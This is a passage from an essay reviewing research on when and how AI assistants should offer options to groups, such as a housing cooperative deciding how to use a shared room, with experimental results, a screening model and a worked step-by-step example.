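In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) placed one person at different points in a chain of AI agents. Each chain planned a story, wrote it, and then reviewed and revised it twice. Whether the person planned or revised, the stories were more varied than those from chains of AI alone. They were about as creative as the AI-only stories when the person planned, but judges found them less creative when the person revised. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what they received, so a person's plan still influenced the story several steps later.

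Something similar could happen if the cooperative gave the assistant its nine ideas and asked it to build on them. The parallel is loose because the chains produced fiction and their contributors never met.

Groups that can choose when to see AI suggestions often prefer to think first. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran workshops in which teams of four to seven people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system, such as a chatbot companion. An early version of their tool posted ideas every few minutes, and participants found it intrusive. The final version offered hints when a team asked for them. Teams mostly used it when they had run out of ideas or were short of time, and one participant reported that nobody wanted to use it until the team had come up with its own ideas.

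Teams with the tool listed 48 per cent more impacts of the chatbot than teams without it, and the tool directly generated fewer than a quarter of the ideas. The comparison included only ten teams, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Another participant commented that team members became less critical of the tool's output under time pressure, which may matter more for menus. If so, teams were most likely to accept its suggestions uncritically at the end, when they had the least time to compare them with alternatives.

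### The screen and the clock

Huang and colleagues argue that the apparent conflict between studies of when AI helps disappears if researchers measure timing from the screen instead of by the clock. They cite an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which AI improved design work at the idea stage but slowed experts down when they carried out their designs. That seems to favour using AI early, while Qin and colleagues' results favour waiting. Both timings in Qin and colleagues' experiment came before any selection, as did the help that benefited Hou's designers.

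Their mathematical model makes the argument precise. A team thinks of n ideas, keeps the best k, and divides a fixed amount of development time equally among them. An assistant that is available during the search adds a further a ideas to the pool before the screen. If the assistant arrives only after the screen, the team adds r of its ideas to the k it has already chosen, without comparing them. The average quality of the team's proposals is then higher with early access than with late access by

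$$\underbrace{M_k(n+a)-M_k(n)}_{\text{screening premium}}+\underbrace{\frac{r}{k+r}\bigl(M_k(n)-\mu\bigr)}_{\text{dilution of quality}}+\underbrace{h\!\left(\frac{B}{k}\right)-h\!\left(\frac{B+\beta}{k+r}\right)}_{\text{dilution of development}}$$

Here M_k(N) is the expected average quality of the best k of N ideas, and μ is the average quality of an unscreened idea.

The screening premium is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best two of four ideas are on average 0.66 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best two of 20 are 1.64 better. Adding 16 ideas to the original four before the screen therefore raises the average quality of the two chosen by about 0.97 standard deviations, if the team recognises the best ones.

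Late ideas lower the average quality of the set because the team has not screened them, so they are only average. If a team selects two ideas from a pool of four, those two average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean. Adding two late ideas halves that to 0.33.

Development is diluted when more proposals share the same time. A team with four proposals instead of two can give each only half as much attention, although a late assistant's help may make up for this. B is the total development effort available, β is the extra help the late assistant gives with development, and h converts the effort spent on each proposal into quality.

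In the model, a sensible team may keep an idea without comparing it because comparing ideas uses up time the team could spend improving its proposals, and that time is most valuable when little is left. In Huang and colleagues' numerical example, a comparison is worthwhile only while about half of the selection stage remains. The team keeps the idea rather than discarding it because it expects some credit for each extra proposal.

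The cooperative would not get that credit, because it can use the room for only one thing. Its members are more likely to ignore a late suggestion, or to let it replace the favourite after very little scrutiny. The screening premium still applies, because it depends only on how many ideas the group compares.

### Five schedules for one assistant

Huang and colleagues tested the model with their 148 student teams. Each team had 40 minutes to invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. They spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best, and 10 on a final review. The teams with AI all used DeepSeek V3.2, but at different times. Four raters with experience in innovation or industrial design then scored the proposals without knowing which teams had used AI.

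| Access to the assistant | Ideas in pool at the screen | Team's own ideas in pool | Submitted text from before the screen | Proposals submitted | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.9 | 22% | 2.1 | 4.39 |
| During search | 19.8 | 1.3 | 71% | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| During search, with a warning | 13.6 | 1.3 | 51% | 2.2 | 4.71 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 1.8 | 32% | 2.5 | 4.87 |
| During selection | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5% | 3.6 | 4.52 |

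Having the assistant during the search raised teams' rated creativity by 0.83 standard deviations over teams without AI. Teams that had it during selection instead, also for 15 minutes, scored 0.62 standard deviations lower than teams with early access and not clearly higher than teams without AI. The two groups with 15 minutes of access made about the same number of queries per team (14.9 and 13.8). Teams with access throughout did as well as those with access only during the search, so having the assistant during selection was not harmful in itself.

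What teams already had when selection began seems to have affected how they used the assistant. Teams that first got the assistant at that stage used 29 per cent of their queries to ask for new options, although they had been told to choose among their existing ideas. The figure was 11 per cent for teams that had used the assistant all along. The late teams also largely abandoned their earlier work. Only 5 per cent of their submitted text matched anything from before selection, compared with 22 per cent for teams without AI.

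Because each member queried the assistant privately, some of its ideas also entered the submission without appearing in the chat. This happened with 9.6 per cent of the assistant's ideas among late teams, compared with 3.9 per cent among early teams. The result may not carry over to a shared menu, since an assistant that replied to the whole group would at least have let everyone see the new options.

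Of the model's three parts, the screening premium has the best support. Huang and colleagues calculated that choosing two ideas from 20 instead of from four should raise scores by 0.46 points, and the observed gain was 0.49. Their calculation assumes that teams screen perfectly and that the assistant's ideas are as good as the teams' own. In Terwiesch and colleagues' product experiments, consumers preferred a model's ideas on average, so better ideas might explain some of the gain. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the late teams gained little even though their submissions contained more of the assistant's text (about 82 per cent of sentences, against 65 per cent).

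There is less evidence of dilution. Raters scored proposals from before the screen no higher than later ones, and the late teams' proposals were no less developed than those of teams without AI. Late access therefore seems to have hurt teams mainly because they couldn't screen a larger pool, rather than because they lost the ideas they abandoned.

The result also depends on whether teams are judged by their average proposal or their best one. The main result uses the average, but a group that needs only one option cares more about its best. On that measure, late access beat no AI by 0.43 points, and its disadvantage against early access shrank to 0.22 points, which was not quite significant. Late access may look better on this measure just by luck, because the late teams submitted more proposals, and when ratings are noisy, the highest score tends to rise with the number of proposals.

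The ratings were noisy. The four raters' combined score had a reliability of only 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two industry raters saw a large benefit from early access over no AI (0.78 points), while the two doctoral researchers saw a small one (0.20 points) that could have been due to chance. A separate panel of ten language models scored teams with early and late access about equally. A group that asked another model to judge its shortlist might therefore not notice what it had lost by searching late.

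The experiment was also limited to students at one Chinese university doing a short, invented task. The assistant was instructed to supply as many ideas as possible during the search and to help refine and evaluate them during selection, so early and late teams got different kinds of help from the same model. Because the screen always came after 15 minutes, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the screen from the effect of elapsed time.

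### A larger pool with fewer of the members' ideas

With early access, the pool grew fivefold and the products improved, but the number of the team's own ideas in it fell by two thirds. That figure may exaggerate the loss, because the software classed an idea as the assistant's if it matched anything the assistant had written during the search. The assistant could read the team's chat, so a member's idea could count as the assistant's if the assistant repeated it in a tidier form. Still, the fall is large, and it fits the Slack experiment in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, in which groups with a shared assistant posted about half as many ideas of their own.

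For product design, this is probably a good trade. Outside experts judged the products by one standard, and the score didn't depend on whether a student or the assistant had thought of the map-reading shoes. In Huang and colleagues' model, each idea also has a single quality that doesn't depend on who proposed it or who will have to live with it.

The cooperative's options have no single quality of this kind. A workshop may be worth a great deal to three members and almost nothing to the other nine. A member's proposal is also evidence of what that member wants, which an assistant's proposal is not. If the woman who repairs furniture reads the menu and keeps her idea to herself, the group loses an option. It also doesn't learn that she has nowhere to work, and more suggestions from the assistant would not replace that information.

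If the cooperative's nine ideas shrank in the same proportion as the students' did, three would remain. If those three were random, the workshop would have a one in three chance of being among them. The full pool might still contain 20 options, so members would see a longer list than they could have written themselves and have no obvious reason to think anything was missing.

This objection is weaker when members have few ideas or similar interests. If all 12 just want the room to earn money, they can judge options by expected income, and it doesn't much matter who suggests them. Many decisions depend on both ideas and interests. A council choosing how to repair a bridge may want as many engineering ideas as possible, but it also needs to hear which residents would be cut off during the work.

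A warning does not seem to solve the problem. In one condition, every response from the assistant ended with a statement in bold italics that it was only an initial reference point and that members should discuss its ideas further. The share of submitted sentences that closely matched the assistant's output fell from 65 to 47 per cent, but these teams had only 1.3 ideas of their own in the pool, the same number as teams without the warning.

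Huang and colleagues found no significant effect of the warning on creativity. The estimate was a loss of 0.17 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.49 to a gain of 0.15. That range includes no change, but also a loss of most of the benefit of early access.

### The case for writing privately first

The natural compromise is for members to write down their ideas privately, then read a menu, and then screen everything together. Neither of the main experiments tested this. Qin and colleagues had participants write first, but each worked alone, so there was no group screen. Huang and colleagues opened the assistant in the first minute of the search, so teams with early access could ask it both before thinking and before the screen. Those teams' own ideas might have fared better if the assistant had opened five minutes later.

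Part of the case for having members write down ideas before they see the menu needs no experiment, because a menu can't stop them from thinking of ideas they have already written down. The group can also use the notes to check the menu's coverage. Members may reach ideas that a longer list from the model would not, since Terwiesch and colleagues found that some parts of the range of human ideas remained hard to reach even with 1,000 AI ideas.

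Older research on groups supports a similar order. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who work individually first and then as a group can outperform groups that interact throughout. Members who write separately don't have to take turns, and junior members don't have to speak in front of senior ones.

The process they recommend differs in that participants first use a model privately to generate and develop ideas, then submit them to an anonymous pool for the group to review. This deals with the social pressure, but the pool could still consist largely of one model's suggestions. A few minutes of writing without AI at the start would reduce that risk.

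But writing first does not ensure that members' ideas survive. The late teams in Huang and colleagues' study wrote first, and only 11 per cent of their ideas survived once the assistant became available. The cooperative would therefore do better to put the members' ideas and the menu's through the same screen, in one list. If the nine ideas stay in private notes while the group discusses the menu, writing them will have achieved little.

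The assistant's role in refining an idea matters too. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), each participant wrote an initial idea and then refined it with a model. The researchers measured how far each idea lay from the centre of everyone's initial ideas. This distance increased by 0.07 when the model asked questions, but decreased by 0.03 when it made suggestions and by 0.09 when it led the refinement. The analysis was exploratory, and its measure would count ideas as more diverse even if they all moved away from the centre in the same direction. Still, it suggests that people who write first can converge afterwards if they let a model rewrite their ideas.

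Bringing an assistant in early may also help. Jannach and colleagues describe studies by Gürkan and Yan in which a chatbot gave teams additional information relevant to their decision. The chatbot improved information sharing and decision quality most when it did this early in the discussion. But a group can ask for facts and options at different times. The cooperative could begin by asking what the building regulations allow, and ask for possible uses only after members had written down their own. Without such facts, someone might spend the writing time on an unworkable idea, such as a laundry that the plumbing can't support.

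Private writing takes time, and members who arrive without ideas may find it discouraging. People can also become attached to what they have written and give the menu less attention than it deserves. Little direct evidence exists on how groups weigh these drawbacks. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), which describes classes where groups reasoned before consulting AI, 90 per cent of students thought that timing affected learning at least sometimes. But these are opinions about learning, from students whose course had taught them to work in that order.

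For the cooperative, five minutes of writing seems a small burden for a decision that will last for years. A fixed rule also seems more dependable than letting the assistant decide when to speak. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), participants in group chats endorsed 34.5 per cent of the moments models chose to contribute, compared with 76.1 per cent of the moments participants chose. The participants had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation first, so the models may be better at this than the gap suggests.

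Even with such a rule, somebody may bring a new idea from a private chat after the group has settled on its shortlist. Huang and colleagues' model implies that the group can recover part of the value of a late option by comparing it with the ones it has kept, although they have not tested this. In the cooperative, all 12 members would compare the new idea with the guest room and the workshop, and would postpone the vote if there were no time to discuss it.

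## How an assistant can present options without closing the discussion

The form of an assistant's answer matters, as well as when the group consults it. The assistant could send the cooperative four finished options and name a favourite, or it could send a list that members can correct and extend. The table grades eight presentation choices by the strongest test each has had. A choice counts as tested with AI in groups only if an experiment varied that choice in groups using AI. "Another setting" covers people working alone, groups without AI, and models tested without people.

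| Presentation choice | Grade | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for members' ideas before proposing any | Another setting | People working alone kept more of their own ideas |
| Ask questions instead of suggesting | AI in groups | Better discussion in one experiment, worse decisions in another |
| Show categories instead of finished options | Another setting | Models' own output became more varied |
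| Name each option's source | Another setting | Labels may have made people adopt AI ideas more often on harder tasks |
| Say what the list omits | AI in groups (general warning); another setting (named omissions) | A warning did not restore members' own ideas, but named possibilities get more weight |
| Make an added option as easy to choose as a listed one | Argued for | A city consultation did this, without a comparison group |
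| Vary the order | Argued for | Survey researchers do this, but its effect on AI menus is unknown |
| Withhold a recommendation until asked | Another setting | Two experiments on individuals disagree |

### Asking before proposing

The timing experiments suggest asking for members' ideas first, and how the assistant asks seems to matter too. In the experiment on choosing a host city, Alsobay and colleagues showed some groups a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. These groups mentioned 1.3 more facts than groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI facilitator produced a clearer gain. It addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. This gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. In groups where everybody contributed, the least active member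 shared about as much with the facilitator as without it. Asking one quiet member "What would you use the room for?" may therefore achieve more than a general invitation to the whole cooperative.

An assistant can also ask questions that prepare people for a discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed a contested US policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what their view was, what they knew, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

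A language model then scored the discussions for qualities such as giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had written alone. Writing alone did not clearly improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

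The same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, which is a weakness, although checks by a second model and by people supported the scores. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start, so the chatbot may not help a group that already leans towards one listed option. The gap between the most extreme members shrank most in the groups that had used the chatbot, so its questions did not keep opinions apart.

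All these groups discussed a single policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether questions produce more options. The result for solitary writing doesn't count against having members list ideas privately, because the participants were explaining a position, not looking for alternatives. It does suggest asking each member for two uses they could support instead of a defence of their favourite. Someone also needs to combine the answers, since Hsu's groups made worse decisions when the agent only asked questions.

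### Questions, suggestions and finished ideas

*Partnering with Generative AI* provides the most direct comparison of questions with suggestions, although its participants worked alone. In the first of two experiments, 486 people each proposed a new use for a car feature such as a camera or a speaker. Most of them refined their idea with GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

- In question mode, the model offered a short fact or an analogy, asked what new idea it might inspire, and later asked questions to help develop the chosen idea.
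- In suggestion mode, it offered three alternative ideas and later three ways to develop the chosen one.
- In model-led mode, it rewrote the participant's idea, which could be at most ten words long.
- In plain chat, it had no special instructions.

Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. The diversity score is the average distance between an idea and the centre of the other ideas produced in the same way. Participants rated their sense of ownership out of 7 and their mental workload out of 100.

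| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Plain chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the question and model-led modes clearly improved quality over working without AI. Model-led mode produced the least diverse ideas, and ideas from question mode were no more diverse than those from plain chat.

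A sample of 20 conversations per mode suggests why. In model-led mode, 90 per cent of participants accepted the rewrite without adding anything. In suggestion mode, 80 per cent added nothing or only minor details. In question mode, everyone sampled developed their idea substantially, and 40 per cent also added something new.

In the second experiment, 640 people proposed products that British university students might buy for under £40. Questions again improved quality over working without AI, by 0.49 standard deviations, while suggestions made almost no difference (0.04). But this time suggestions led to more diverse ideas than questions did. Compared with ideas the model rewrote in one step, ideas were 1.04 standard deviations more diverse in suggestion mode and 0.39 in question mode. Plain chat also produced more diverse ideas than question mode. *Partnering with Generative AI* describes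 this as a replication of all the key findings, which is too generous. Questions did better on quality and ownership in both experiments, but the results conflict on whether questions or suggestions better preserve diversity.

Quality ratings also didn't always match students' intention to buy, which averaged 2.51 for products from question mode, 2.34 for products made without AI, and 2.24 for products the model had rewritten in one step.

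The diversity scores compare strangers' ideas, so they are mainly relevant to diversity across groups. Question mode also supplied some content, since each early question came with a fact or an analogy. An assistant could do the same for the cooperative by pointing out that the room has its own street entrance and asking what that makes possible. Members would then have something to work with but would still think of the option themselves.

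### Lists that members can extend

An assistant can also give people categories to fill. Instead of suggesting a guest room or an office, it could list hosting and work and ask for ideas under each. The evidence for this comes mostly from Jain and colleagues' tests of models' output, not of people's ideas. In workshops run by Govers and colleagues, teams readily used a feature that sorted their ideas into clusters. They preferred the AI to act as a facilitator and a source of expertise rather than as another teammate with ideas.

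People can also overlook what a set of categories leaves out, as they did with the pruned fault trees. An assistant should therefore build its categories from what members have already proposed, then ask which needs those categories don't cover.

Naming the source of each option would show members which ideas came from one another and which came from the model. Piumsomboon (2026), in *Self++*, proposes badges that would do this, for example by letting an emergency doctor tell an AI prognosis from a colleague's. The paper presents a design framework but does not test it. Labels could also have unwanted effects. Some senior members in Lee and colleagues' experiment ignored arguments because an AI had posted them, while people in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study may have relied more on labelled AI ideas when a task was hard.

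The reason behind an option may matter more than its label. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 participants. All were told that an AI had written the proposals from interviews with people in the study, so the experiment can't show whether that notice had any effect. Only some participants could explore the personal experiences behind other people's positions. Those who could saw the decisions as more legitimate and reported more trust, even though everyone faced decisions that went against their own preferences. For the cooperative, this suggests presenting an option as "a workshop, because I repair furniture for neighbours and have nowhere to do it" rather than just "workshop". In a group of 12, such a reason would probably identify the person who gave it, so the assistant should ask their permission before sharing it.

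Saying that a list is incomplete seems to achieve little. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the warning did not lead teams to come up with more ideas of their own, and the students with pruned fault trees underestimated what was missing even though they had read that the categories might not cover everything. Naming a particular gap should work better, because people give a possibility more weight once it is named. For example, an assistant could say "Nothing here would earn money" so that members know where to look. It can do this only for gaps it can detect, such as an empty category or an idea it cut for length. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that technology undermines people's autonomy if it limits their available actions without their knowledge, which is a principled reason to disclose such cuts.

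When a member adds an option, the assistant should repost the whole list with the new option in the same format as the others. If the menu is a poll with four buttons and the workshop appears only in a comment, members can choose a gym with one tap but have to write a message to support the workshop. The wiki survey avoided this by turning approved additions into ordinary choices.

Varying the order of the options is simple if each member receives the list privately. In a shared chat, the group could instead start its discussion at a random point in the list. In any one meeting, an option could still benefit from its position, but the model's usual ordering would no longer determine which one.

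### Evidence without a recommendation

Most decision aids recommend an option and then explain why. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI. The system may help people rule out unlikely options or think of new ones, but they decide which to examine. It then provides evidence for and against each option they choose, or compares it with another. If a group were choosing between a workshop and a guest room, a member who asked about the workshop would learn about its likely uses and noise, rather than why the assistant preferred the guest room.

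One way to build such a system is to calculate the weight of each piece of evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the usual definition is

$$\operatorname{woe}(h:e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the hypothesis is that members would use a workshop every week, and that the assistant is three times as likely to find several neighbours already repairing furniture at home if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. That finding has a weight of log 3, or 1.10. If finding a bedroom next door is half as likely when the hypothesis is true, its weight is −0.69. If the two findings are independent whether or not the hypothesis is true, the weights add up to 0.41, which multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises an even chance to 60 per cent. An ordinary assistant would have no data behind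 such figures for the cooperative, so it would do better to state the reasons in words.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a system based on these weights. People made more accurate decisions with it, and relied on it less, than with a system that gave recommendations or one that gave only explanations. But they were slightly more likely than users of the recommending system to ignore the AI when they should have followed it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports less favourable results from a test in which evidence appeared only when participants asked for it. They made limited use of the evidence, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

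In both tests, individuals chose among options that the researchers supplied, and the results may differ for reasons other than how the evidence was shown. Still, if an assistant waits for questions, people may not ask any. The assistant could show one point for and one against each shortlisted option by default, and offer more on request.

The approach suits a group whose members have ideas that aren't on the list, because it treats their options the same way as the model's. A devil's advocate attacks only the favourite. But an assistant that withholds a recommendation can still sway the group, as the shifts in the charity experiment suggest. For example, giving three good arguments for a guest room and one weak one for a workshop in effect recommends the guest room.

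### When a short list is the better answer

Interface designers commonly advise keeping lists short and putting the most likely option first. This follows from a broader aim, which *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes as minimising mental effort and letting people reach their goals with as little work as possible.

This advice is right for many requests. If a pipe bursts in the empty room, the assistant should tell whoever asks to shut off the water, without first collecting views from 12 people. If the cooperative needs an evening for its next meeting, the assistant can offer three dates, with the most likely first. The advice also suits choices that matter little or are easy to reverse, such as which shelf to buy. In these cases members mostly want the same thing, and a slightly better option isn't worth the time it takes to find. Deciding how to use the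 room is different because members want different things from it and will live with the decision for years.

A more open process takes effort. Question mode took much more mental effort than letting the model rewrite the idea. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), evaluative AI also requires more thought, and decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, the AI facilitator sent each group about seven messages averaging 79 words, which meant reading about 550 words during a ten-minute discussion. Human facilitators wrote about 80 words in total. Even so, neither that experiment nor Córdova and colleagues' found that facilitation made the task feel more demanding.

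Some people will ask for options directly. In comments on the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues counted 39 people who wanted the summarising facilitator to guide them more proactively, for example by offering concrete options, and 71 who wanted it to interrupt less. But 134 people who preferred the principles facilitator praised its questions. Enríquez and colleagues warn that satisfaction can conflict with good deliberation, because people may prefer agreement to challenge. That doesn't justify refusing a plain request for options, but an assistant can ask the group whether to list them immediately or after everyone has written down their own.

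Developers' published rules support respect for people's own judgement, but only in general terms. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells its Claude models to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting their own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic also worries that a model talking to so many people could influence society far more than one person could, a concern that also applies when many groups receive the same menu. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell its models not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by selectively omitting viewpoints. A model could follow both sets of rules and still leave a workshop out of the four options it sends the cooperative, because it could do so without having an agenda.

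### The cooperative's decision, step by step

The cooperative could combine these choices as follows. The example is invented, and none of the experiments tested the whole sequence.

1. A member asks what the group could do with the room. The assistant replies to everyone: "Do you need an answer now, or can you spare five minutes? If you can, please each send me two uses you could support and a sentence on why. I'll share the ideas without names." Ten members respond, and their messages contain seven of the nine ideas, including the workshop.

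2. The assistant writes privately to the other two: "I haven't heard from you yet. Is there anything you would use the room for, even occasionally?" One proposes a music room. The other, the only member who wants a library, doesn't reply.

3. The assistant posts the ideas in members' own words and adds: "I've treated the bicycle store as part of the workshop. Is that right, and have I misunderstood anything else?" The member who suggested the store explains that she needs a dry place to park, not tools, so the assistant lists it separately.

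4. The assistant looks for gaps: "Your ideas cover work, leisure, household services, hosting and income. Is there a need that none of these covers? The room also has its own street entrance. What could that make possible?" Someone suggests a parcel room for deliveries.

5. Only now does the assistant add ideas of its own: "Here are 11 options. Nine came from members, and I added a gym and a shared kitchen. I haven't checked costs or building rules, and one member hasn't replied. Send me any other option and I'll add it for everyone to rate."

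6. Each member receives the 11 options in a different random order, with the message: "Please rate every option from 0 to 10 for how well it would suit you. I'll share the results when everyone has finished."

7. The assistant draws up a proportional slate, which contains the workshop, the guest room, the laundry and the playroom. It explains: "I used a rule that gives any three members who agree a claim to a place. The other seven options are below with their ratings. Any of you can ask to bring one back."

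8. Before the discussion, the assistant gives one point for and one against each of the four, then adds: "Name any option and I'll give you more evidence on both sides. I won't recommend one unless you ask." It mentions noise as a drawback of the workshop, and the electrician tells the group that the wiring is suitable.

The list that members rated covered eight of their nine original ideas (89 per cent), compared with 33 per cent for the first menu. Four of the nine ideas (44 per cent) passed the screen.

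The private messages in this sequence might make some members suspicious. Participants in Córdova and colleagues' experiment rated a shared facilitator higher than private ones on seven of eight measures, and one participant disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". The cooperative's assistant can reduce this suspicion by telling everyone what it is asking privately and posting all the ideas in one list.

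Little of the high coverage is due to the model. It comes almost directly from asking members for their ideas and writing down the answers, which a person could have done by hand. High coverage also doesn't show that the cooperative will choose well, since a group can still make a poor decision from a complete list.

If the first six steps take 20 minutes, 12 members use four hours of combined time before the discussion starts. A group with less at stake could keep only the first and fifth steps, in which members write down their ideas and the assistant posts them in one list with its own. In this example, the shorter version would still have covered seven of the nine ideas.
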